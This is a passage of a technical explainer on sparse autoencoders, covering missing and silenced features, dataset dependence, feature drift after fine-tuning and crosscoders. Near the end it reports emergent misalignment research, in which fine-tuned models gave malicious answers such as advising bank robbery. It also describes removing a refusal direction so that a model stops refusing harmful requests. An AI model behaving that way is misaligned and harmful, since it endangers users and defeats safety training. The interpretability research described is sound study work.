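The rates were typically between 20% and 60%. With a single adjective, they rose in later layers and levelled off at around 50%. Most of the loss came with the first adjective, and going from one to five typically added about 20 percentage points. The pattern was similar in Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B.

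These rates are high, but the lost features may not concern shovels. Adding an adjective also moves the noun one place further into the sentence and changes the word before it. A feature for nouns directly after "a", or one of the dense features that track position in a sentence, should become silent in this test. Adding words that move the noun without describing it would show how much of the loss comes from the description.

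Bolik and colleagues next asked whether the lost features had been active earlier in the model's computation on the longer phrase. They took the SAE from the layer where the loss occurred and applied it to the activation vectors of all earlier layers. They also divided the lost features by pre-activation into near zero and clearly negative. For JumpReLU SAEs, near zero means no further from zero than the feature's own threshold, and for the others it means between −0.1 and 0.1. These are the results with one adjective:

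| Model | SAE type | Lost features active in an earlier layer | Pre-activations of those features on the noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | JumpReLU, with Matryoshka training | 50–80% at the peak in middle layers | mostly near zero |
| Llama 3.1 8B | JumpReLU | about 40% | more often near zero than negative |
| Mistral-7B | ReLU | about 80%, from few layers | almost all negative |
| GPT-2 Small | TopK | 50–80% at the peak in middle layers | mostly neither |

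In the smallest Gemma model, about 80% of the lost features that had been active earlier were near zero on the noun. Bolik and colleagues conclude that these features mostly disappear because the activation vector no longer extends along their directions, rather than because something pushes against them. They also think the model still uses many of the lost features, since these were active in earlier layers.

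The second conclusion goes too far, because a feature's activity in an earlier layer suggests that the information was there but doesn't show that the model used it. An SAE trained on one layer may also give misleading values on another. A useful baseline would be how often randomly chosen features are active in at least one earlier layer, since each additional layer gives a feature another chance to be active.

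The two pre-activation groups are also rather coarse. If a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 3, 2.9 and −2.9 both count as near zero, although the first only just misses the threshold. For Mistral-7B, the limit of 0.1 doesn't depend on the scale of the pre-activations. If they typically vary by several units, almost every silent feature in a ReLU SAE will count as negative, so Mistral may be less of an exception than it looks.

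The result was less clear for features that had not been active in any earlier layer. Few were consistently negative or consistently near zero across the whole phrase and all layers. On the noun itself, they were more often near zero, at least in the Gemma and Llama models.

Absorption might explain the losses if, for example, a feature for yellow tools takes over from the one for tools. Bolik and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause, because Matryoshka SAEs should then have lost fewer features than the other types, and the trends were broadly similar. But only the Gemma models had Matryoshka SAEs, so the comparison also mixes different language models. Pre-activations near zero aren't evidence against absorption either, because full absorption produces them in the calculation with "short". A more direct test would check whether the decoder direction of a newly active feature contains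 the lost feature's direction.

Interference is another possible explanation, since adding "yellow" could accidentally reduce the reading along a direction for shovels. To test this, Bolik and colleagues added up to 2,000 randomly chosen decoder directions to the noun's activation vector, scaling their sum to the length of the original vector. In the Gemma models, positive weights caused similar losses in some early and middle layers. But these losses didn't grow with depth as they did with real adjectives, so interference probably explains only part of the losses that adjectives cause.

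When Bolik and colleagues combined two known concepts in synthetic data, the active features in a ReLU SAE were usually those active for either concept alone, if the SAE was wide enough. SAEs can therefore keep concepts apart when the concepts occur independently. Adjectives and nouns don't occur independently, since "rusty" describes shovels more often than "delicious" does, and the experiments with hierarchical concepts showed how much co-occurrence matters.

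### Silence forced by TopK

Some of the loss is unavoidable in a TopK SAE because, as Bolik and colleagues note, it can't keep all its old features active while adding new ones. If k is 32 and 8 new features become active on "shovel" after "yellow", then 8 of the old ones have to become silent, and the lost-feature rate is 25%.

Competition between features probably explains the odd result for GPT-2. Most of the lost features there were neither negative nor near zero, so their pre-activations were above 0.1. In a TopK SAE, only competition can silence such a feature.

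Comparing a feature's pre-activation with the lowest one in the top k can show whether competition silenced it. Suppose a feature for tools has a pre-activation of 3.1 on "shovel", where the lowest active feature has 2.8. On "yellow shovel" it again has 3.1, but the lowest active feature now has 3.4, so the tools feature is silent only because other features have higher pre-activations. If its own pre-activation had dropped to 0.2, competition would be a poor explanation.

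Features in BatchTopK SAEs don't compete this way after training. Bussmann and colleagues describe how these SAEs then apply one fixed threshold to all tokens, so a feature's activity no longer depends on the other features. The Gemma SAEs in the adjective study also use thresholds, so this kind of competition can't explain their losses.

### Diagnosing a silent feature

If a feature usually responds to contract law but is silent on a passage about an indemnity clause, the easiest thing to check is its pre-activation, which is most informative when compared with the feature's pre-activations on other texts. Suppose the threshold is 3, and the pre-activation is usually around 8 on contracts and around 0.2 on unrelated text. A value of 2.7 on the indemnity clause would mean that the feature partly detects the concept. A value of 0.2 would be no different from unrelated text, which could mean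 that the concept is absent or that another feature has absorbed it.

To separate these two, train a probe for contract law on the same layer and look for active features that share its direction. If p is the probe's direction and d is an active feature's decoder direction, the feature's contribution is

```
share = z (d·p) / (x·p)
```

where z is the feature's value and x the activation vector. If a feature for indemnity clauses has a value of 50, d·p is 0.12 and x·p is 10, its share is 6/10, or 60%. That would pass the 40% threshold for full absorption. The feature should also be silent on most other contract law, because otherwise it may simply be a better general feature.

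| Does the probe find the concept? | What else do we see? | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | A more specific active feature has a large share | Absorption |
| Yes | The pre-activation is as high as usual, but k others are higher | TopK competition |
| Yes | The pre-activation is raised but below a fixed threshold | The feature detects the concept too weakly here |
| Yes | The pre-activation is near zero and no active feature has a large share | The SAE reconstructs the concept badly, or spreads it over many features |
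| No | The pre-activation is near zero | The concept may be absent at this point in the model |

Absorption is evidence that the activations contain the concept and that the general feature does not always detect it. To check whether the model also uses the concept here, researchers can repeat the test with "short". They remove the specific feature, then remove only the part of it that is not along p, and compare the effects on the output.

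If TopK competition is the cause, the feature's silence is weak evidence that the concept is absent, and the pre-activation is a better detector than the feature's value. If a fixed threshold is the cause, lowering it might recover the missed passages but will usually also add false alarms. Labelled examples can show whether recovering those passages is worth the extra false alarms.

When a probe detects the concept but no active feature contributes much, the inactive feature may be mislabeled. A feature labeled "indemnity clauses" might actually respond to the words "hereby agree", so it would be inactive on an indemnity clause that doesn't contain them. The probe may also have learned legal style in general, and testing it on legal text about other subjects can help show whether it has.

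A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, since it may have been trained on too few examples or the wrong kind. The concept could also be on a different token or in a different layer. In Chanin and colleagues' experiment, the model had moved information about the first letter from the word to the answer position by about layer 18, so someone who examined only the word in the late layers could miss where the model was using that information.

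## Can a concept have no feature at all?

An SAE's dictionary can lack a feature for a concept that the language model clearly has, most often because the concept was too rare in the text used to train the SAE. Finding no feature for a concept is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

### The London boroughs

The best-known example comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which trained three SAEs on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. When asked, the model could list all the London boroughs, and in many areas it could name tens of individual streets. But even in the largest SAE, with about 34 million features, the researchers found features for only about 60% of the 32 boroughs, leaving roughly 13 with no feature that they could find.

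The researchers searched for such features by giving the model a short phrase, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and taking the five most active features on the last token. Claude then wrote an explanation of each feature, and a person judged whether any explanation specifically described the concept. This search could have missed a borough's feature if it ranked below the top five, was active only on an earlier token or received a bad explanation, so the true coverage could be higher than 60%.

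The model might also identify a borough through a combination of features. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together specify New York City. The model's ability to list the boroughs also doesn't prove that each one has its own direction in this layer. The example is strong evidence that a model can know about something for which its SAE has no feature, but weaker evidence about where in the model that knowledge is.

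### How common does a concept have to be?

Templeton and colleagues also checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Elements that the training text mentioned often almost always had a feature, and rarely mentioned ones usually didn't. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having a feature was slightly below one divided by the number of live features, meaning those that aren't dead. This gives roughly the following thresholds:

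| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live | Even chance of a feature at about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 mention per 1 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 mention per 3 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million | 1 mention per 12 million tokens |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many features as the smallest, but it has features for concepts only about 11 times as rare, because most of its features are dead. If the pattern continues, a dictionary would need about a billion live features to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The pattern is based on concepts with one-word names, and the frequency counts are crude. For example, the count for the element lead includes the verb.

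Training neglects rare concepts because a feature's benefit is averaged over all tokens. Suppose a feature for one borough would remove a squared error of 50 on one token in 100 million, for an average benefit of 0.0000005 per token. A feature that removes a squared error of 0.01 on one token in a thousand has an average benefit of 0.00001, or 20 times as much. An SAE with room for only one of them should learn the second.

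Researchers choose the number of features before training, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes this number from the unknown number of concepts that the layer represents. A larger dictionary also makes accidental matches more likely. When *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matches features of vision-model SAEs to labelled concepts, it therefore subtracts the score that an untrained SAE would get. The paper's method also has trouble with rare concepts. For birds with purple underparts, none of the four retrieved images showed the right colour.

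Even common concepts can lack a feature of their own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that reconstruction alone can't reliably separate two concepts that always occur together in the SAE's training text. One feature for the pair reconstructs the activations just as well as two.

### What the SAE leaves out

If a dictionary has no feature for a concept, some of the concept's direction should end up in the dark matter, the part of the activation vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct. In the toy SAE from the beginning, let x − b = (p, q), with p well above A's threshold and q positive. Without feature B, the error would always be (0, q), which is a linear function of x. With B in the dictionary and a JumpReLU threshold of 1.0, the error is (0, q) when q is at most 1.1 and (0, 0.1) when q is larger, which is not a linear function of x.

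A missing feature therefore tends to leave an error that is linear in x, whereas a feature that is sometimes inactive leaves an error that is partly nonlinear. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark separate the two parts by fitting a matrix M that predicts the error as well as possible from the activation vector:

```
e               = x − x̂
linear error    = Mx
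nonlinear error = e − Mx
```

The fit also includes a constant, omitted here. Using SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they collected about 247,000 activation vectors from the Pile, fitted M on 150,000 of them and tested it on the rest. Depending on the SAE, M predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, described in the abstract as about half. The squared length of the error was easier to predict linearly, with 70–95% of its variance explained.

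As dictionaries grew, the linear error shrank, but the nonlinear error's share of total variance stayed roughly constant, at least in the two middle layers with the most SAEs to compare and at a fixed number of active features. This fits the idea that larger SAEs learn some missing features that had been part of the linear error. In the other layers, the nonlinear error also decreased somewhat.

Engels and colleagues tested this idea by training new SAEs separately on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error left by one SAE with 16,000 features. The new SAEs did not explain about 54% of the variance in the linear error and 59% in the nonlinear error. Descriptions of their features also predicted the features' activations about 5 percentage points better for the linear error. These fairly small differences suggest that the nonlinear error contains fewer missing features, but they don't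 show that it contains none.

The nonlinear error also affects the language model's predictions. When the researchers replaced the activation vector with the SAE's reconstruction, the model predicted text less well, and adding back either part of the error improved its predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

### Why larger SAEs fail on the same text

Engels and colleagues found that larger and smaller SAEs mostly fail on the same tokens, so using them together does little to cover more of the text. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, they could predict a larger SAE's squared error on each token quite well by multiplying a smaller SAE's error by a constant. The prediction became less accurate as the difference in size grew, but it remained good.

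The likely reason is that a token's nonlinear error hardly changes as the dictionary grows. The larger SAE mainly reduces the linear error, but doesn't remove all of it, and the trend suggests that some would remain even in a very large SAE.

The source of the nonlinear error is less clear. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that the simple encoder in most SAEs may be unable to find the right combination of features even when the dictionary is correct. Engels and colleagues tried a slower search that picks features from the existing dictionary one at a time. It lowered the unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged, so a weak encoder is probably not the main cause. However, the search was greedy and the dictionary came from an SAE trained with the simple encoder, so a different method might do better.

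None of this shows how many rare concepts are missing. A concept that occurs once in 12 million tokens has only about a 2% chance of appearing in a sample of 247,000 tokens. Even if it appeared, it would contribute almost nothing to the total variance. An SAE could explain 99% of the variance in a model's activations and still have no feature for any of the 13 missing boroughs.

To look for a concept in the dark matter, a researcher can train one probe on the activation vectors, one on the SAE's reconstructions and one on the errors. If the activation and error probes work on new examples but the reconstruction probe fails, the activations contain the concept and the SAE has lost it. If the reconstruction probe works too, the SAE has kept information about the concept, even if no single feature represents it.

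### The same model with different SAE training text

In the Claude experiment, the SAEs' training text closely resembled the model's, so a concept that was rare in one was also rare in the other. We therefore can't tell whether rarity in the SAEs' text or in the model's mattered. Changing only the SAEs' training text separates the two effects.

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs on activations from Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. One used text from the Pile and the other used LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Both SAEs had 32,768 features and were trained on 400 million tokens, with all other settings the same. The researchers then checked how well each SAE reconstructed a known direction in the model that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

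They computed this direction from 64 pairs of requests by subtracting the average activation vector on the harmless requests from the average on the harmful ones. They then repeated the calculation using each SAE's reconstructions instead of the activation vectors. The chat SAE's direction was much closer to the original than the web-text SAE's. In a separate test, they approximated the original direction with only a few decoder directions from each SAE. A single feature from the chat SAE gave a closer approximation than 32 features from the web-text SAE.

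Variance explained, the usual measure of SAE quality, barely reflects such a large difference. On chat data, the chat SAE explained 81% of the variance and the web-text SAE explained 75%. An SAE can therefore score only slightly worse overall and still be far worse at representing the concept a researcher cares about.

The language model was the same in both cases, so the web-text SAE's poor result can't mean that the model lacked the direction. The choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. An SAE trained on chat data with the base model's activations, taken before chat training, reconstructed the direction better than one trained on web text with the chat model's activations. Kissane and colleagues trained only one SAE in each condition, all with ReLU and on versions of one small model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

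### Three ways to add missing features

If ordinary training text leaves out a concept, researchers can train on text that contains it. They have done this by training a new SAE on one domain, fine-tuning a general SAE on rare text, and adding a second SAE to model the first one's errors.

O'Neill and colleagues trained new SAEs on layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers (roughly 50 million tokens). These SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance than the general Gemma Scope SAEs, and M predicted less of their remaining error. One of their features was for infectious mononucleosis, while the Gemma Scope examples include features for the words "often" and "get", but these are selected examples. The medical SAEs were also trained on text in the same format as the evaluation text, mostly multiple-choice questions, so some of the improvement may come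 from learning that format.

Muhamed and colleagues started with a general 16,384-feature SAE for Gemma 2B. They searched a large web corpus for text similar to 9,200 tokens of physics papers, then fine-tuned the SAE on the 13.9 million tokens they found. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same original SAE on the whole corpus. The physics SAE had features for more of the rare words in physics papers than the comparison SAE did. However, the researchers counted a word as covered if it was among the ten output words that any one feature promoted most, and this doesn't show that the feature detects the concept in a text.

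They also tried a loss function that gives more weight to badly reconstructed tokens:

```
L_t = (1/t) · log( average of exp(t · loss) )
```

Suppose 99 tokens have a loss of 1 and one token has a loss of 5. The ordinary average is 1.04. L_t is 1.43 with t = 1 and 4.54 with t = 10, where the single bad token largely determines the result. Using this loss further increased the coverage of rare words and gave features whose descriptions better predicted their activations, although Muhamed and colleagues expect such features to be less precise. However, a badly reconstructed token could be garbled text rather than an instance of a rare concept.

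Their most direct evidence about missing features comes from a small model that classifies people in short biographies as professors or nurses. They trained the classifier only on male professors and female nurses, so it could rely on gender. They then removed the features that carried gender and measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession:

| SAE | Worst-group accuracy | After retraining the classifier |
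|---|---|---|
| General, 32,768 features | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised, 32,768 features | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to 4,096 features | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, cut to 4,096 features | 78.8% | 88.5% |

Cutting features from the dictionary made it much harder to remove gender, although the language model still contained the same information. Fine-tuning the remaining features on 8 million tokens of relevant text restored most of the lost ability to remove it. With the full dictionary, retraining the classifier almost eliminated the specialised SAE's advantage of 12.5 percentage points, so the general SAE was probably missing little that mattered here.

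The third method leaves the general SAE unchanged. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, trained a second SAE with 1,024 features to predict the first one's error on text from one domain. It reads the same activation vector x, and its output is added to the first SAE's reconstruction. On average, it adds about five active features per token. The table shows the share of variance explained:

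| Domain | Qwen 2.5 7B, before → after | Llama 3.1 8B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57% → 72% | 55% → 70% |
| Russian | 46% → 73% | 66% → 71% |
| UN debates | 69% → 77% | 67% → 76% |

On general text, the results changed by less than 1%. Fine-tuning the whole Qwen SAE on UN debates instead raised the variance explained on the debates to 85%, but lowered the variance explained on general text from 72% to 52%. Keeping the old features fixed therefore seems sensible for anyone who still needs them.

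The second SAE may not need to be trained on the error. Adding 1,024 randomly initialised features to the original SAE and training only those gave the same 77% on UN debates, with slightly more active features. Most of the gain may come from the new features and relevant text. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a chain of SAEs, each trained on what the previous ones failed to reconstruct, and doesn't need a special domain.

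### Does a new feature show a new concept?

All three methods leave the language model unchanged, so the new text can't have added anything to it. If a new feature reliably distinguishes chemistry texts that the SAE has never seen, the model's activations already contained that distinction. But the distinction may be one of wording or format, as with the reasoning features that responded to stock phrases. When Muhamed and colleagues trained an SAE repeatedly on their small physics sample, reconstruction improved on similar papers but got worse on physics text written as instructions. They suspected that the SAE had overfitted to the format of the papers.

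The number of features for a domain mostly reflects the researchers' choices. Koriagin and colleagues chose to add 1,024 features for chemistry and 1,024 for UN debates, so the equal counts don't show that the model knows equally much about each.

An SAE trained on narrow text can also merge concepts that it would separate if trained on broader text. If the medical questions mention a certain blood test only in connection with mononucleosis, an SAE trained on those questions may learn one feature for both the test and the disease, even if the language model distinguishes them.

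A second SAE trained on the first one's errors can also mislead by relearning a concept the dictionary already has. In the toy example, the first SAE misses q whenever B is below its threshold, so a second SAE could learn a feature that is active mainly in those cases. That feature would look new but represent the same concept as B.

Suppose a researcher adds features trained on discharge notes and finds one that seems to represent drug interactions. Testing it on textbooks and patient forums would show whether it depends on the format of the notes. A probe for drug interactions, trained on the original activation vectors with examples from several sources, would show whether the model represents the concept without relying on the new SAE for evidence. The researcher could also compare the new feature with all the old ones on the same texts, including their pre-activations, because an old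 feature just below its threshold may already have represented drug interactions.

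## What do active and silent features show after fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning a model on contracts may make a feature more active on contracts, but it may also make the feature more active on recipes and football reports. We need to know how much the feature changed on both kinds of text before concluding that it reflects something the model learned about contracts. The measured change also depends on the SAE, which is usually trained on activations from the model before fine-tuning.

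### Two models and two kinds of text

The basic comparison has four cells. These are average activations for an invented feature:

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 0.5 | 1.7 | +1.2 |
| Other text | 0.2 | 1.0 | +0.8 |

```
domain-specific change = (1.7 − 0.5) − (1.0 − 0.2) = 0.4
```

The feature's activation rose by 1.2 on contracts and by 0.8 on other text, so only 0.4 of the increase is specific to contracts. Measuring only contracts would overstate this effect as 1.2. Comparing contracts with other text only in the fine-tuned model would give 0.7, which includes a difference of 0.3 that existed before fine-tuning.

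Both models should read the same texts. If each model is instead measured on its own answers, a feature that responds to rude language will be more active in the ruder model because its answers contain more rude words, even if the feature would respond identically in both models to any given text.

Thresholds can also distort the comparison. Suppose fine-tuning raises a ReLU feature's pre-activation by 2 on all text, from 0.5 to 2.5 on contracts and from −3 to −1 on other text. The feature's value rises by 2 on contracts but stays at zero elsewhere, so the change looks specific to contracts. Comparing pre-activations shows that the increase is the same on all text.

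### Reusing the original model's SAE

Researchers often run activations from the original and fine-tuned models through one SAE trained on the original model. This keeps the features the same for both models, but a feature that becomes silent after fine-tuning is hard to interpret. The model may have lost the concept, or the concept's direction may have rotated away from the feature's encoder direction.

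Suppose a concept has direction (1, 0) before fine-tuning and (0.6, 0.8) afterwards, with a strength of 2 in both cases. The SAE has one feature with encoder direction (1, 0) and another with (0, 1), both with a threshold of 1.5. The first feature's pre-activation falls from 2.0 to 1.2, so it becomes silent. The second feature's pre-activation rises from 0 to 1.6, so it becomes active. A single concept has rotated, but it looks as if the model has lost one concept and started using another.

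A new probe trained on the fine-tuned model's activations can show that the concept is still there. A probe from the original model would have the same problem as the feature, because both were fitted to activations from before fine-tuning.

A concept that the model learns during fine-tuning may have no feature in the old SAE. It could still activate existing features whose directions overlap with its own, but a list of features that changed would not include one for the new concept.

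### How well do SAEs transfer?

The old SAE is more useful if it can still reconstruct the fine-tuned model's activations, and how well it does this varies a lot. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* tests two older models. Between Mistral-7B and a version fine-tuned on mathematics, the average cosine similarity of the activation vectors was 0.96, and the SAE still worked reasonably well. Between Gemma-2b and a version fine-tuned on Python code, the similarity was 0.67, and nearly every measure of the SAE's quality was much worse. The Python model started from a chat version of Gemma, so it had gone through an extra round of fine-tuning, and the comparison doesn't show that code changes a model more than mathematics does.

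Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, studied transfer more systematically in six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained TopK SAEs on the base models with web text, then applied them to the chat versions. Switching from web text to chat text raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added only another 2–3%. The change of text therefore mattered more than the fine-tuning, and a researcher who changed both at once would wrongly attribute the effect of the text to the fine-tuning. The Qwen models showed hardly any loss, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's original training data.

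They then looked at tokens on which the base and chat models differed most, with a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up about 13–17% of tokens, depending on the layer. Two ratios summarise what the SAE did with them:

```
explained ratio    = MSE(x_chat, x̂_chat) / MSE(x_chat, x_base)
intersection ratio = features active in both models / features active in either
```

The explained ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the SAE's reconstruction was closer to the chat model's activation vector than the base model's activation vector was. The intersection ratio was between 0.1 and 0.5, so the two models shared only about 18 to 67 of each SAE's 100 active features per token. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift. In their view, fine-tuning recombines existing concepts and changes when they are active, and does not create new ones.

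The low overlap is good evidence that different features become active, but weaker evidence that no new concepts appear. With an explained ratio of 0.7, the SAE's error is 70% as large as the difference between the two models, so it could easily include a concept that has no feature. The small overall loss in reconstruction doesn't rule this out, since rare concepts hardly affect that loss.

Their case study concerns refusal, which chat models learn during fine-tuning. They calculated a refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B from harmful and harmless requests, subtracting averages as Kissane and colleagues did. They then selected the old SAE's features that most strongly separated the two sets of requests, once using the chat model's activations and once the base model's. Only 5 of the top 64 features were the same in both selections.

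Combining the 64 features from the chat model gave a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.51 to the refusal direction. Removing this direction from the chat model's activations lowered the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. Adding it made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests. The 64 features from the base model had much weaker effects. Removing their combined direction left about 70% of answers safe, and adding it made the model refuse under 5% of the harmless requests.

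Features that existed before fine-tuning can control refusal, at least in combination. But 64 of them leave about 74% of the refusal direction's squared length unexplained. Some of that could be new, or it could have existed before fine-tuning but be missing from an SAE trained on web text, since such SAEs represented a similar direction badly in an earlier experiment. The base model also has no chat template (the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's), so the two models received the requests in different formats, and some of the apparent drift may come from the template.

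### Rewriting or recombining?

Chopra describes fine-tuning as rewriting parts of the model's representations, which sounds like the opposite of recombining them. His experiments started from the chat version of Gemma 3 1B, so what he calls the base model had already been fine-tuned by Google. He fine-tuned separate copies on four tasks, using 2,000 examples for three of them and 50 for tool calling, and compared each copy with the original on held-out examples from the same task. These are the average cosine similarities in layer 22 at the end of training, for an SAE with about 262,000 features:

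| Task | Activation vectors | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Inference between sentences | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.976 | 0.873 |

(The paper's introduction gives 0.509 for the lowest of these values, without naming the dictionary size.)

The gap between the columns may arise partly because a large part of an activation vector can be the same on every token. Suppose this constant part makes up 90% of the squared length, fine-tuning leaves it unchanged, and the part that varies with the text is perpendicular to it. If c is the cosine similarity of the varying parts before and after fine-tuning, the similarity of the whole vectors is 0.9 + 0.1c. An overall similarity of 0.96 then means c is only 0.6. The SAE subtracts an offset and applies thresholds, so it responds mainly to the varying part.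 Comparing the activation vectors after subtracting their average would show how much of the gap the constant part explains.

Chopra also concludes that safety training is unusual because it affects early layers more than late ones, based on 30 "flipped" features in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22. However, his procedure takes the ten most affected features for each unusual direction of change, so these counts only show that layer 7 had three such directions and layer 22 had one. For refusal training, the SAE features had a similarity of 0.898 in layer 7 and 0.707 in layer 22, so the late layer changed more, as it did for the other tasks.

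His claim that fine-tuning disturbs unrelated features is more plausible but also rests on small numbers. After training on sentence inference, 4 of the 10 flipped features in layer 22 (40%) were features for code. He tested each copy only on its own task, which fills just the top row of the two-by-two table, so we can't tell whether a feature changed because of the task or would have changed on any text.

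The two papers agree more than their wording suggests. Both find that the set of active features changes a lot. Chopra finds that activation vectors stay similar on average, while Galichin and colleagues find that they don't on a substantial minority of tokens. These findings are compatible, since average similarity can be high even if a minority of tokens change a lot. Chopra's fine-tuning was also much lighter than full chat training. The papers do disagree about whether the changed features mean that the model has rewritten its concepts or is reusing them. Chopra doesn't report how well the old SAE reconstructs the fine-tuned activations, which would be the obvious first check. Galichin and colleagues trained SAEs on the chat models, and these SAEs could contain features for new concepts, but the paper uses them only as a benchmark for reconstruction.

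### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids part of this problem by learning from both models at once. It reads the base and chat models' activation vectors on the same token and computes one value f for each feature, but each feature has two decoder directions, d_base and d_chat. If a concept exists only in the chat model, the feature should need no d_base, so its length should shrink to zero. The standard score for this is

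```
Δ = ½ · (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))
```

A score of 1 means the feature is exclusive to the chat model, 0 means it is exclusive to the base model, and 0.5 means both decoder directions have the same length.

Many features in early crosscoders seemed to be chat-only. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that most of those they examined were artefacts of the sparsity penalty, which adds f · (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖) to the loss for each feature.

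In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a direction that the base model uses weakly. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.08 in the base model. With f = 1 and a penalty weight of 0.2, the best decoder length for each model is the true strength minus 0.1, or zero if that is negative, which gives 0.9 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. Δ is then 1, even though the concept exists in both models.

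In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared concept with separate features for the two models. If the concept has strength 1 in both models, a shared feature adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the sparsity penalty. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature add 1 each, for the same total, so the penalty does not push training toward the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one from each model, with identical directions.

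To detect these errors, they developed a test called latent scaling. It takes a chat-only feature's contribution, f · d_chat, and finds the multiple β of it that best fits the base model's activations. It does the same for the chat model and divides:

```
ν = β_base / β_chat
```

A truly chat-specific feature should have a ν near 0, and a shared one near 1. Repeating the calculation on the crosscoder's reconstructions and errors shows which problem occurred. If the feature fits the crosscoder's errors on the base model, the cause is shrinkage. If it fits the crosscoder's reconstructions of the base model, other features already represent the concept there.

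Minder and colleagues replace the penalty with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features. A shared feature takes up one place within that limit instead of the two that separate features would need, which favors sharing. BatchTopK also puts no direct penalty on decoder length. They trained both kinds of crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The crosscoder with the penalty had 3,176 features that looked chat-only, most of which failed latent scaling. The BatchTopK crosscoder had fewer features that looked chat-only, but more that passed latent scaling.

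They also tested whether these features account for the chat model's behaviour. They added the chat-specific contributions of selected features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, they split the 3,176 features with the highest Δ into two halves. Over the first few tokens of a response, the more chat-specific half closed 50% of the gap and the other half only 6%. In the crosscoder with the penalty, features with a higher Δ did no better than those with a lower Δ. This is good evidence that the correction works, at least in the middle layer of a small model.

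Even a feature that passes all these tests may not represent a new concept. About 40% of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features were active mainly on chat template tokens. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept the model learned during chat training from an old one that has become active in new situations, and the feature-drift account depends on this distinction.

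### The "toxic persona" feature

The best-known attempt to explain a result of fine-tuning with one feature is OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). Betley and colleagues had found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. The OpenAI team reproduced this effect by training models on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. One model trained on bad car advice suggested that someone who needed money quickly should rob a bank.

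They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model and used it on the chat model before and after fine-tuning. They then narrowed down the features as follows:

1. Measure each feature's average activation on 44 test prompts, and rank the features by how much it rose. The ranking averages over nine misaligned models.
2. Take the top 1,000 and steer the original GPT-4o with each one at the same strength.
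3. Keep the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers, and find the greatest strength for each that leaves at most 10% of answers incoherent.
4. Keep the ten with the strongest effect, and check whether subtracting them makes the misaligned models behave better.

Of the final ten features, the one with the strongest effect on the behaviour ranked tenth by rise in activation. None of the nine features ranked above it was among the final ten, and another of the ten ranked 573rd. A large rise in activation was therefore a poor guide to how much a feature affected the behaviour, and a researcher who had stopped at this ranking would probably have credited the wrong feature.

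In web text, this feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it responds to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), especially those that tell the model to play an unscrupulous character. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction made GPT-4o answer like a cartoon villain, and subtracting it suppressed misaligned answers in the fine-tuned models. The other 960 candidates from the second step had weaker effects at the same strength, so pushing the model in just any direction that fine-tuning strengthened doesn't have the same effect.

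The "persona" label needs separate evidence, because the feature might respond to toxic language in general. The feature's peak activation separated persona jailbreaks from other jailbreaks with a ROC-AUC of 0.93, and from harmless prompts with a ROC-AUC of 0.96. This supports the label, but the grader counted a prompt as a persona jailbreak only if it described the character in detail. Such prompts are probably longer, and a feature's peak activation tends to rise with length. Comparing jailbreaks of equal length would show whether length explains the separation between them.

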